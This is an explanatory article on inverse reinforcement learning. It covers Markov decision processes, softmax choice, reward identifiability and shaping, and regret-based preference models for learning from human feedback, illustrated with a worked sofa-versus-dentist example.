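# Reward accumulation and optimal planning as models of people in inverse reinforcement learning

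## Reward, return and optimal policies

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. A researcher records a person's choices, writes a mathematical account of how choices follow from wants, and searches for the wants that would make the recorded choices likely. The account is usually a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice that engineers also use to compute how a robot should behave. In the standard version, researchers assume that people care about the total reward they collect over time. They also make a separate assumption that people plan so as to collect as much of it as possible.

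### States, actions and rewards

An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state describes the situation in which someone has to choose. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward r(s, a) is a number for that step alone and excludes everything that happens afterwards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that still matters. For example, if a cavity that opened last month will hurt tomorrow, today's state must include the cavity.

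Almost anything can be a state or an action. Sutton and Barto's examples of actions range from the voltage on a robot's motor to the decision whether to go to graduate school, and a state can be mental, such as not being sure where an object is.

A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole course of behaviour, with later rewards possibly counting for less:

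G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the first reward counts, and at γ = 1 a reward next year counts as much as one today. Discounting also has a purely technical use, because it can keep the sum of rewards finite when behaviour goes on forever. For example, a reward of 1 at every step has an infinite undiscounted sum, but adds up to 10 with γ = 0.9.

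Because the return isn't known in advance, planning uses expected returns. The state value V(s) is the return someone can expect from state s onwards, and the action value Q(s, a) is the return they can expect from s if they take action a first. Both depend on what the person does later. Unless another policy is named, V and Q assume the best one, and an optimal policy is one that reaches these values in every state. The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so it measures how much expected return the person loses by taking a worse action.

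Richard Bellman's equation ties these quantities together:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over the possible next states s′

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) among the available actions

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, and the value of a state is the value of its best action. For a policy other than the best, the equation uses an average of the Q values, weighted by that policy's action probabilities, instead of the maximum. The equation matters because anyone who has the right V can behave optimally over the long run by looking one step ahead and picking the action with the highest value.

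*Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses a small grid to show that a state's value can differ widely from its reward and depends on the agent's policy. An agent moves around 25 squares with γ = 0.9. Any move from one special square earns 10 and takes the agent to the bottom edge, where bumping into the wall costs 1. If the agent moves at random, the special square has a value of 8.8, less than its reward of 10, because the agent will probably hit the wall next. If the agent moves optimally with the same rewards, the square has a value of 24.4, because the agent can walk back up and collect the 10 again.

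### The sofa and the dentist

Most of what follows uses a much smaller problem. A person with a bad tooth has one evening to decide what to do. They can stay on the sofa, which is pleasant (+1) but leads to a day of toothache (−5), or go to the dentist, which is unpleasant (−2) but leads to a healthy day (0). Rewards are not discounted, the consequences are certain, and nothing after the second day counts.

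Bellman's equation can be solved backwards from the end. Nothing follows the toothache day or the healthy day, so their values are just their rewards, −5 and 0. The evening's action values are then Q(sofa) = 1 − 5 = −4 and Q(dentist) = −2 + 0 = −2. The value of the evening is the larger of the two, V = −2.

| | Reward tonight | Reward tomorrow | Q | Advantage | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
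| Sofa | +1 | −5 | −4 | −2 | 12% |
| Dentist | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 88% |

The optimal policy is to go to the dentist every time. The evening's rewards alone point the other way, by a margin of 3.

### Softmax choice

Real people don't go to the dentist every time, and a model that gives the sofa a probability of zero breaks down the first time someone stays in. The usual repair is softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

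π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)), summing over all available actions b

The last column of the table comes from this formula with β = 1: e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.88. *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026), which uses the same rule for human behaviour, treats β as the consistency of someone's choices. The person chooses each option half the time at β = 0 and the dentist 98% of the time at β = 2. As β grows further, the policy approaches the optimal one.

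The 88% is somewhat suspect because it depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward in the example were multiplied by ten, nothing about the person would change, but with β still at 1 the predicted probability of choosing the sofa would fall to almost zero. "β = 1" therefore means very little without a fixed unit of reward. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fixes a common unit of utility across its games and tests, so that one β can carry over from one to another.

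Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the exponential form of the softmax policy from two conditions. Better actions must be more likely, and the relative odds of two actions must depend only on the gap between their values, not on what other actions are available. The second condition is a form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. With three or more actions, only an exponential satisfies both conditions. With two actions, any increasing function of the gap does, so the dentist example illustrates softmax choice but gives no reason to believe in it.

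Pitis also points out that the condition fails when actions resemble one another. If the person can also sit in an armchair, with exactly the same consequences as sitting on the sofa, the formula divides the probability among three actions. The chance of going to the dentist then falls from 88% to 79%, even though a sensible person wouldn't skip more appointments because they had another place to sit.

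The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce used the independence condition in 1959 to describe how people choose, and Pitis uses the same formula to prescribe how an artificial agent should choose. The rest of the MDP is also used both to describe and to prescribe choices.

### A robot's MDP and a person's

A robot's designer chooses its reward. In Sutton and Barto's chapter, a can-collecting robot receives 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. These numbers express what the designer wants. Sutton and Barto insist that rewards should specify only what to achieve, not how to achieve it. A chess program should be rewarded for winning, because if it were also rewarded for capturing pieces, it might find a way to capture pieces and still lose the game. Given the reward, an algorithm computes a policy, which is a recommendation for how the robot should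 act. If the robot keeps getting stranded, the designer can change −3 to −30, because the number is a design choice and not a fact about the robot.

For a person, the computation runs in the opposite direction, from observed behaviour to the reward, and the policy is a hypothesis about psychology. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) represents the person's preferences as a reward function, their environment as an MDP, and their behaviour as a policy, with a "behavioural model" of how the policy arises from the reward. Optimality is one of the common choices of behavioural model. Like an engineer, a researcher studying a person can be wrong about which policy is best, but the researcher can also be wrong about whether the person follows it, and that error carries over into the inferred reward.

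The other parts of the model also change meaning when it is applied to a person. For a robot, the transition probabilities describe physics. An exercise in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) has a drone fly through a storm, where the wind is more likely to push it in a random direction the closer it is to the centre. These probabilities are properties of the storm, and better measurements would improve estimates of them. A person's choice depends on what they believe will happen. If the person on the sofa thinks toothache will follow with probability q, their action value for the sofa is 1 − 5q. Staying in is then optimal for anyone who puts q below 0.6, even if the toothache is in fact certain.

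Researchers often close this gap by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a strong assumption and describe a study that could do without it. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so Anderson and colleagues took the reward as known (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it) and solved for the servers' beliefs about where to serve. They concluded that the players served suboptimally because their beliefs were distorted. Outside sport, researchers rarely know the reward so well in advance.

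The discount factor γ changes meaning in a similar way. Gammelli and colleagues describe it as something the engineer sets to suit the problem, commonly close to 1 so that the robot takes the future into account. In a model of a person, γ is a claim about how patient they are. With discounting, the sofa has a value of 1 − 5γ, so it is again the right choice for anyone with γ below 0.6. This threshold is the same as the one for the belief q because the two multiply the same term, giving a value of 1 − 5γq when both are included. A single evening on the sofa therefore can't distinguish an impatient person from an optimistic one. According to Rawat and Rust, researchers often treat the discount factor as known, which removes this ambiguity by assumption.

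### What counts as an error

The largest difference is in the meaning of "error". When the wind pushes the drone left, the randomness is in the transitions, not in the choice of action, and the optimal policy takes it into account. Engineers sometimes also deliberately put randomness into the policy, because a learning robot has to try actions that look bad to find out whether they really are bad.

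The 12% of evenings when the person stays on the sofa are harder to interpret. Rawat and Rust survey two research traditions, one in economics and one in machine learning, that arrived at the same softmax formula with different ideas of what it describes.

In the economists' version, the person always chooses the better option, even on the evenings they stay on the sofa. Each evening, something like rain or a good film gives one option an extra pull, which the person feels but the researcher can't see. If these pulls follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the choices of a person who optimises perfectly look to the researcher exactly like those of a softmax chooser.

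Machine-learning researchers more often add a bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy of the policy, so that the best policy is a mixed one. Rawat and Rust doubt that this describes human psychology, since it isn't clear why anyone should care how random their own policy is. Pitis offers a partial answer by treating the bonus as the value of being able to choose, compared with having the same mixture of outcomes imposed from outside. But he proposes this as a principle for designing agents, and separate evidence would be needed to show that people value their options by that amount.

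A plainer interpretation is that the person wanted to go to the dentist and made a mistake. Bayesian IRL, an early probabilistic method, models the behavior this way.

The same behaviour and rewards can mean that inconsistency leaves the person slightly worse off or better off, depending on which of these readings is right. If the sofa evenings are slips, the person's expected return is 0.88 × (−2) + 0.12 × (−4), or about −2.24, which is worse than the optimal −2. If they reflect unseen pulls, the average value of an evening is about −1.87, which is better than −2, because the person stays in only when staying in suits them. The entropy bonus produces the same −1.87. The difference doesn't affect Q in the dentist example, because the second day offers no choice. It does affect Q in longer problems, because Q includes the values of future states, and those values include the bonus.

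Much applied work doesn't choose between the readings. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training AI systems on people's comparisons of their outputs, calls softmax choice the standard model of human decision-making and notes that researchers usually treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback. That number combines the effects of tiredness, carelessness and misunderstanding.

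### Accumulation and planning

In an accumulation model, choices or judgements depend only on reward already collected or experienced, while in a planning model they depend on the future reward a person expects, given their beliefs about the world. The standard model of a person combines the two ideas, since the planner aims to accumulate reward. Under that model, it is therefore slightly confused to ask whether IRL treats people as accumulators or as planners. In the dentist example, the reward collected by the end (−2 for the dentist, −4 for the sofa) is exactly the return the planner expected.

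The two ideas can lead to different judgements of behaviour that isn't finished. Suppose a second person watches a video clip of the evening on the sofa and another of the evening at the dentist, both ending at bedtime, and has to say which evening went better. If they add up the reward in the clips, the sofa is better, +1 against −2. If they think ahead to the next day, the dentist is better, −2 against −4. A viewer could reasonably do either, and a theory of how people choose isn't enough to predict how they will judge.

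The two models also differ on learning. Someone who has never left a cavity untreated may not know that it leads to toothache. If they learn only from results, they will need a bad day or two before they choose to see a dentist, while someone who plans from a friend's warning may need none. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that softmax choice describes a failure to optimise the true reward and is not itself a model of learning or exploration. To represent a learner, the paper has to add the assumption that the person's estimates of reward or action value approach the true ones over time. Early choices then reflect estimates that may be far from the true values.

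People can also plan badly, failing to work out the best course of action even when they know everything relevant. Some of this is unavoidable. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* puts the number of states in backgammon at about 10²⁰, far too many for solving Bellman's equation exactly to be practical, and treats optimality as an ideal that agents can only approximate. Rawat and Rust conclude from chess that humans evidently aren't perfect optimisers, because AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, beats every human player.

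Softmax noise covers only some kinds of bad planning. Lowering β in the dentist example makes the person more erratic, but even at β = 0 they go to the dentist half the time, so no amount of noise would make them stay on the sofa most evenings. Someone who hates toothache just as much (−5) but ignores everything after tonight, and who makes a softmax choice with β = 1 between tonight's rewards of +1 and −2, stays on the sofa 95% of the time. A researcher who assumes that this person plans ahead, and who knows the other three rewards and β, can still fit the behaviour perfectly. Odds of 95 to 5 require the sofa's Q to exceed the dentist's by 3, which happens when the reward for a day of toothache is 0, so the researcher would conclude that the person doesn't mind toothache.

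## Inferring reward from behaviour

The researcher who concluded that the person on the sofa doesn't mind toothache was working backwards through an MDP, from behaviour to reward. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) posed the general machine learning problem of finding the reward an agent is optimising, given its behaviour over time and a model of its environment. Control theorists already had a version of this problem, which Rawat and Rust trace to Rudolf Kalman's work in 1964, and economists had been solving a closely related one since the 1980s.

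### Explaining behaviour and copying it

According to Arora and Doshi (2021) in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, Russell suggested that IRL could supply computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. He also argued that a reward transfers to new situations better than a policy does. A slight change in the environment can make a policy useless, but anyone who has the reward can compute a new policy.

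In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) presented the field's first algorithms and named two purposes for them: to find out what reward a natural system is optimising, and to build capable agents through apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a skill from an expert's behaviour.

These purposes set different standards. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward, though it may never recover that reward. This is good enough for a machine that only has to fly a helicopter as well as the pilot does, but not for a psychologist who wants to know what the pilot cares about.

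### The optimality condition

Ng and Russell began with the easiest case, in which the researcher knows the whole policy and the policy is optimal. They attached rewards to states, so that R is a list with one number per state, and they used the label a₁ for whichever action the agent takes in each state. They proved that always taking a₁ is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

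Here P_a is the table of transition probabilities for action a, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R equals R + γP_a₁R + γ²P_a₁²R + …, which adds up the reward now, the expected reward one step later, and so on. So the product gives the value of every state for someone who always takes a₁. Multiplying it by P_a₁ gives the expected value of the next state after a₁, and multiplying it by P_a gives the same for a.

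In words, from every state, a₁ must lead to a next state at least as good, on average, as any other action would. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this from Bellman's equation. The current state's reward drops out of the comparison because the person receives it whatever they do.

To put the dentist example into this form, we have to count being on the sofa and being in the dentist's chair as states that follow the decision. For someone who always goes to the dentist, the condition comes down to a single line:

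R(chair) + R(healthy day) − R(sofa) − R(toothache day) ≥ 0

The rewards in the example give −2 + 0 − 1 + 5 = 2, so they pass. R = 0 also passes, because 0 ≥ 0, and it does so in every MDP, since any matrix multiplied by a list of zeros gives zeros. If someone wants nothing, every policy is optimal for them, which is why *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this solution degenerate. Giving all the states the same reward has the same effect.

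The condition therefore rules out some rewards but does not identify a single one, so Ng and Russell needed another way to choose. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains their two heuristics. The first prefers rewards that make the chosen action beat the next best by as much as possible, within a limit on the size of any reward. The second prefers rewards that are small and mostly zero. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes both as a single optimisation, in which a penalty λ multiplies the total size of the rewards.

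The heuristics are sensible, but they don't reveal anything about the person. With a limit of 5 in the dentist example, the optimisation gives +5 to the chair and the healthy day and −5 to the sofa and the toothache day if λ is below 1, and zero everywhere if λ is above 1. Neither result shows how much the person actually likes the sofa.

### Guess, solve, compare, update

People aren't perfectly consistent, so later methods model their choices with a softmax instead of assuming strict optimality. Most of these methods guess a reward, work out the behaviour it would produce, compare that with the observed behaviour, and adjust the guess, repeating these steps until the predicted and observed behaviour are close. *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this loop in its review of the field.

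*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart et al., 2008) developed the best-known version for noisy records of how people drive and navigate. This version usually treats the reward as a weighted sum of measurable quantities, called features, such as minutes of travel. Suppose a researcher has seen the person go to the dentist on 88% of evenings, and knows that the sofa is worth +1, the dentist −2 and a healthy day 0. The researcher wants to find the weight on one feature, days of toothache.

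They might start by guessing a weight of 0. The next step is to solve the soft Bellman equation, working backwards from the end. It keeps Bellman's formula for Q, but in the formula for V the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum:

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over the available actions

If the guess is 0, Q is 1 for the sofa and −2 for the dentist, so softmax choice predicts a dentist visit on only 5% of evenings.

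The researcher then runs this policy forwards and counts the features. The policy predicts toothache after 95% of evenings, but the observed figure is 12%. The update multiplies the gap, 0.12 − 0.95 = −0.83, by a step size and adds the result to the weight. With a step size of 2, the weight falls to −1.7. The next round predicts toothache after 79% of evenings, and the weight falls to −3.0. The corrections shrink as the gap closes, and the weight settles at −5.

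The name comes from a different way of deriving the same procedure. In a larger problem, many policies would produce the observed average amount of toothache. Ziebart and colleagues choose the most random of these, the one with the highest entropy, on the principle that a model shouldn't contain more structure than the data require. That policy is softmax choice with soft values.

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir's Bayesian IRL (2007) estimates a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. The researcher gives every candidate reward a prior probability, then uses softmax choice to calculate how likely the observed behaviour would be under each. Since there are too many candidates to check them all, a sampling algorithm moves from one reward to another, solving the MDP each time and spending more time on the rewards that are more probable given the data. If the candidates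 are a toothache weight of −5 and a weight of 0, a single visit to the dentist multiplies the odds in favour of −5 by about 19, because the visit had a probability of 88% under −5 and 5% under 0.

The prior still matters a great deal. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's heuristics amount to picking the most probable reward under a prior under which most rewards are likely to be zero.

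Bayesian IRL also uses the ordinary Bellman equation, with a maximum, because it treats departures from the best action as mistakes. Its predictions therefore differ from those of maximum-entropy IRL whenever tomorrow contains choices. Suppose there are two equally good ways to spend the healthy day, each worth 0. In Bayesian IRL, the day is still worth 0 and the dentist rate stays at 88%, but in maximum-entropy IRL the day is worth log 2, or about 0.69, and the rate rises to 94%. This is the armchair problem from the previous section, except that tomorrow's duplicate option affects tonight's choice.

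### The same equations in economics

John Rust derived softmax choice and the soft Bellman equation in the 1980s without assuming that people make mistakes. The unseen pulls in the previous section come from his dynamic discrete choice models, in which choices look random because the researcher lacks information. If the pulls follow a Gumbel distribution and are independent from one day to the next, the average value of the best option is exactly log Σ exp Q, which is also the formula for V in maximum-entropy IRL.

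The fitting procedures match as well. Rust's method searches for the reward that makes the observed choices most likely, solving the soft Bellman equation for each reward it tries. Rawat and Rust show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the slope of the log-likelihood is the observed feature count minus the predicted one, which is the maximum-entropy update. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) also treats the two as one statistical model. Since the predicted probabilities are identical, a researcher can't tell from choice records alone whether a person likes variety or knows something the researcher doesn't.

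Rust's account, however, makes it easier to see how the inferred reward could be wrong. It requires the pulls to be independent from one day to the next. If the person dreads the dentist for a month after a painful visit, the sofa evenings will come in runs, and a model that assumes independence will attribute those runs to the reward. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and say that researchers adopt it to keep the computation manageable.

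Economists accept such assumptions because they want to predict behaviour under conditions nobody has observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been so high, and has varied so little, that economists couldn't tell directly from past data what a cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then simulated the effects of lower taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off and reduce emissions.

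### Routes in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of. It uses 110 million trips to estimate a reward with 360 million parameters, and improves route quality by 16–24%. The model treats road segments as states and turns as actions. Learning a reward takes far less work here than learning a policy, which would have to cover every destination separately. With a reward, the system can score each road segment once and then search for the best route to any destination.

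The 16–24% gain is the relative increase in how often the top-scoring route exactly matches the one a traveller took. For driving worldwide, the match rate rose from 42.8% using travel time with hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%. This is a substantial improvement at this scale, although the top-scoring route still differs at least slightly from the traveller's about half the time.

In nine test cities, the choice between models of randomness made almost no difference. A version of Bayesian IRL matched 49.9% of driving routes and maximum-entropy IRL matched 50.1%. A hybrid, which allows for random choices over the next ten steps and assumes the best route after that, matched 50.3%. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, but a gain of 0.2 percentage points is weak evidence for that.

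The 360 million parameters include a separate adjustment for every road segment, and one of these shows how much an inferred reward can differ from what people want. A route in Nottingham passes a gate that is never closed, but the map data wrongly marked the road as private, which made it look like a poor choice. Drivers used it anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment. This reward is useful for recommending routes because it corrects the map error, but it doesn't mean that drivers enjoy passing the gate.

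### What an 88% dentist rate leaves open

In the toothache calculation, the answer of −5 was correct only because the researcher already knew the other three rewards. Without them, an 88% dentist rate with β = 1 fixes one quantity, the difference of 2 between the two Q values:

r(dentist) + r(healthy day) − r(sofa) − r(toothache day) = 2

This is one equation with four unknowns. The true rewards satisfy it, but so do the rewards of a person who likes dentists (+2) and is indifferent to everything else. So does a set in which the sofa is terrible (−4), the dentist is unpleasant (−2) and toothache doesn't matter. More evenings of data wouldn't distinguish these three sets, because they all predict the same choices every evening.

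Suppose a medicine prevents the toothache, so that an evening on the sofa also leads to a healthy day. With the true rewards, the sofa is now worth 1 and the dentist −2, so the person would stay in 95% of the time. With the other two sets of rewards, the predicted behaviour does not change.

| | Sofa | Dentist | Toothache day | Healthy day | Dentist rate | Dentist rate with medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
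| True rewards | +1 | −2 | −5 | 0 | 88% | 5% |
| Likes dentists | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Shaped rewards | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 88% | 88% |

A perfect fit is therefore very weak evidence that a reward is right, because some reward always fits perfectly. Rawat and Rust, and van der Laan and colleagues, both point out that the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities, used as a reward, reproduces any softmax policy. In the dentist example, this reward is −2.1 for the sofa, −0.1 for the dentist and 0 for either kind of next day.

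### Potential shaping

The third set of rewards in the table comes from the true ones by potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Choose any number h(s) for each state, with h = 0 once everything is over, and replace the reward with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

The person gains h(s′) in reward for moving to the next state and loses it on leaving. Over a whole course of behaviour, these gains and losses cancel, apart from the h of the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does, so the person's choices don't change.

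Setting h to −5 for the toothache day and 0 for the other states moves the toothache's penalty to the evening before. The reward for the sofa drops from +1 to −4, and the reward for the toothache day rises from −5 to 0. Setting h for the evening to −4 as well adds 4 to the rewards for both of the evening's options, and the shaped rewards then match those of the person who likes dentists.

Shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity if the researcher has the transitions, the discount factor and the softmax model right. Van der Laan and colleagues state that every reward producing the same softmax policy is a shaped version of the true one. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in terms of state values. For any values assigned to the states, exactly one reward produces the observed policy with those values. There is one free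 number per state, so the dentist example has three, for the evening, the toothache day and the healthy day.

The shaped rewards give the wrong prediction once the medicine is available because their formula contains the transition probabilities, which the medicine changes. The −4 is +1 for the sofa plus −5 for the state it used to lead to, and it stays at −4 when the sofa leads somewhere else. If the researcher had recorded −4 for "sofa, then toothache" and +1 for "sofa, then a healthy day", the shaped rewards would still give the right prediction. But the researcher has only seen the sofa followed by toothache, so can't tell how much of the −4 comes from the sofa.

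Some questions have the same answer under every shaped reward. Van der Laan and colleagues show that behaviour identifies the difference in value between two policies, as long as the transitions stay the same. In every row of the table, always going to the dentist is worth 2 more than always staying in. Predictions about a bonus don't depend on which shaped reward is used either. If someone offered the person a treat worth 1 for each visit to the dentist, the predicted rate of going would rise to 95% under all three sets of rewards.

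For other questions, economists often assume the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. This can be reasonable. Rawat and Rust describe a model of people reading serialised fiction, in which Peter Lee and colleagues give zero reward to quitting the story. In the dentist example, the equivalent would be to set the reward to 0 for the sofa and for both kinds of next day, where there is nothing to choose. The dentist's reward must then be +2 to satisfy the equation, so this routine normalisation implies that the person likes going to the dentist. Rawat and Rust warn that such assumptions are "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor still fits the observed behaviour perfectly and can ruin predictions for a new environment.

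Machine-learning researchers have tried to learn the shaping term and remove it. Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) trained one network for the reward and another for h, and tested the result on a simulated four-legged "ant". After they disabled two of the ant's legs, an ant trained by pure imitation failed completely, while one retrained with the separated reward learned to crawl. Their guarantee holds only if the transitions are deterministic and the reward depends on the state alone. Rawat and Rust note that economic applications rarely meet those conditions.

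### Watching someone in several environments

The researcher can also use the medicine to find the true rewards. Suppose they watch the person before and after it becomes available and see the rate of choosing the dentist fall from 88% to 5%. With the medicine, both options lead to a healthy day, so the new rate shows that the sofa is better than the dentist by 3. The earlier equation then shows that a healthy day is better than a day of toothache by 5. Both figures are correct, and they rule out both incorrect alternatives in the table.

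The researcher still doesn't know the overall level of the evening's rewards or of the next day's, so can't tell whether the person dislikes the dentist or just likes the sofa more.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a general result of this kind. If someone makes softmax choices with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, their behaviour identifies the reward up to a single constant. The dentist example leaves two constants because the evening and the next day each happen only once. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) helps explain what "sufficiently different" means. A false reward fits the behaviour in both environments only if it is a shaped version of the true reward in both, so the two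 environments must have no shaping in common beyond adding a constant.

With people, it is harder to infer reward by comparing behaviour under different discount factors than by comparing behaviour in different environments. A researcher can change someone's environment, for example by giving them medicine, but can't change how patient they are. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) describes two experts who act in different MDPs, with different transitions and discount rates, but optimise the same reward. Two robots can be designed to share a reward, but two patients who discount the future differently may also have different rewards, for example if one dislikes going to the dentist more than the other.

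The size of the difference between environments also matters. A medicine that worked 1% of the time would be enough in theory, but it would lower the dentist rate only from 88.1% to 87.5%, and the researcher would need tens of thousands of evenings with and without it to detect the change reliably. Rawat and Rust cite a general result from 2024, by Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour, that with finite data the error in the inferred reward depends on how much the environments differ, not just on whether they do.

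*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that chooses the environments in which it observes an expert. It first cycles through the available environments to roughly estimate the reward, then repeatedly selects the one where demonstrations would add the most information. In the experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The method assumes that the researcher knows how noisy the expert is. If that assumption is wrong, the method's guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the expert's behaviour is from optimal.

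That qualification applies to people in particular. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasises, every IRL method has to assume some relationship between reward and behaviour, so a researcher using one can mistake a planning error for a want. Wrong assumptions about a person's beliefs cause the same problem. Suppose the person has the medicine but doesn't trust it, and keeps going to the dentist on 88% of evenings. A researcher who assumes that the person knows it works will conclude from the two environments that the dentist is better than the sofa by 2 and that toothache is no worse than health. The second environment was meant to rule out the explanation that the person simply likes going to the dentist, but here it appears to support that explanation.

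## Reward collected and regret in judging behaviour

Researchers can also learn a reward from someone who only watches. They show the person two stretches of behaviour, called segments, and ask which one is better. This is a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements replace a hand-written reward. It is useful because a person can judge how a robot moves without knowing how to control it.

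Segments are usually short clips from a longer course of behaviour, so the viewer has to judge behaviour that is unfinished. To infer a reward from the viewer's answers, the researcher needs a preference model, which is a formula for the probability that someone with a given reward will prefer one segment to the other. The researcher then searches for the reward that makes the recorded answers most likely. The choice of formula matters because an answer that supports a reward under one formula can count against it under another.

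### Two ways to score a segment

In the partial return model, the viewer adds up the reward inside each segment and makes a softmax choice between the totals:

P(prefers segment 1) = logistic(partial return of 1 − partial return of 2)

Here logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which is the softmax formula for two options with β = 1. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised this model in 2017. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) found that nearly all recent work on learning from such comparisons assumed this model, including the work behind ChatGPT.

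They proposed scoring segments by regret instead, which is the expected return that the actions in a segment gave up compared with the best actions:

regret = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)], summing over the steps in the segment

P(prefers segment 1) = logistic(regret of 2 − regret of 1)

Each term in the sum is an advantage with its sign reversed, so a segment made up of optimal actions has a regret of zero and any other segment has a positive regret. When transitions are deterministic, the values of the states in the middle cancel, leaving

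regret = V(first state) − [partial return + V(last state)]

This form shows that the partial return model leaves out how good the situation is at the start and at the end of the segment.

For the sofa and dentist clips that end at bedtime, the partial returns are the evening's rewards. The regret is −2 − (1 − 5) = 2 for the sofa clip and −2 − (−2 + 0) = 0 for the dentist clip.

| What the viewer sees | Score | Sofa | Dentist | Predicted preference |
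|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evening | Partial return | +1 | −2 | Sofa, 95% |
| The evening | Regret | 2 | 0 | Dentist, 88% |
| Both days | Partial return | −4 | −2 | Dentist, 88% |
| Both days | Regret | 2 | 0 | Dentist, 88% |

When the clips include the next day, the toothache counts towards the partial return, and both models give the same answer. The regret model's answer doesn't change, because regret already included the toothache when the clips ended at bedtime.

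Knox and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a likely crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape has incurred a penalty so far, so partial return is higher for the car that is about to crash.

### When the models agree

The two models always make the same prediction if transitions are deterministic, both segments start in the same state, and both continue until the episode ends. The first state then has the same value for both segments and the last state has a value of zero, so only the partial returns can differ.

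Deterministic transitions matter because regret measures the quality of decisions, not their outcomes. Suppose that the tooth settles down by itself one time in five. Choosing the sofa is then worth 1 − 0.8 × 5 = −3, still 1 less than the dentist's −2. But if the viewer watches both days of a case in which the tooth settles down, the sofa's total is +1 and the dentist's is −2. The partial return model predicts that 95% of answers will favour the sofa, while the regret model predicts that 73% will favour the dentist. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and the interface.

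Some researchers avoid the disagreement by not using short segments. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, needed simulated human judgements for tasks such as controlling traffic and giving insulin to a diabetic patient. Computing regret in these tasks takes a lot of computation, and they considered partial return a poor model of how people judge segments, so they compared whole trajectories by total reward. However, a single judgement of 5,760 steps of insulin dosing gives very little information about which doses were wrong.

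### What each kind of judgement reveals

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited preferences generated by it are enough to recover the optimal policies. They proved that the regret model is identifiable. Under this model, the highest-ranked segments are those with zero regret. These segments contain all the optimal actions and no others, so the ranking shows which actions are optimal in every state.

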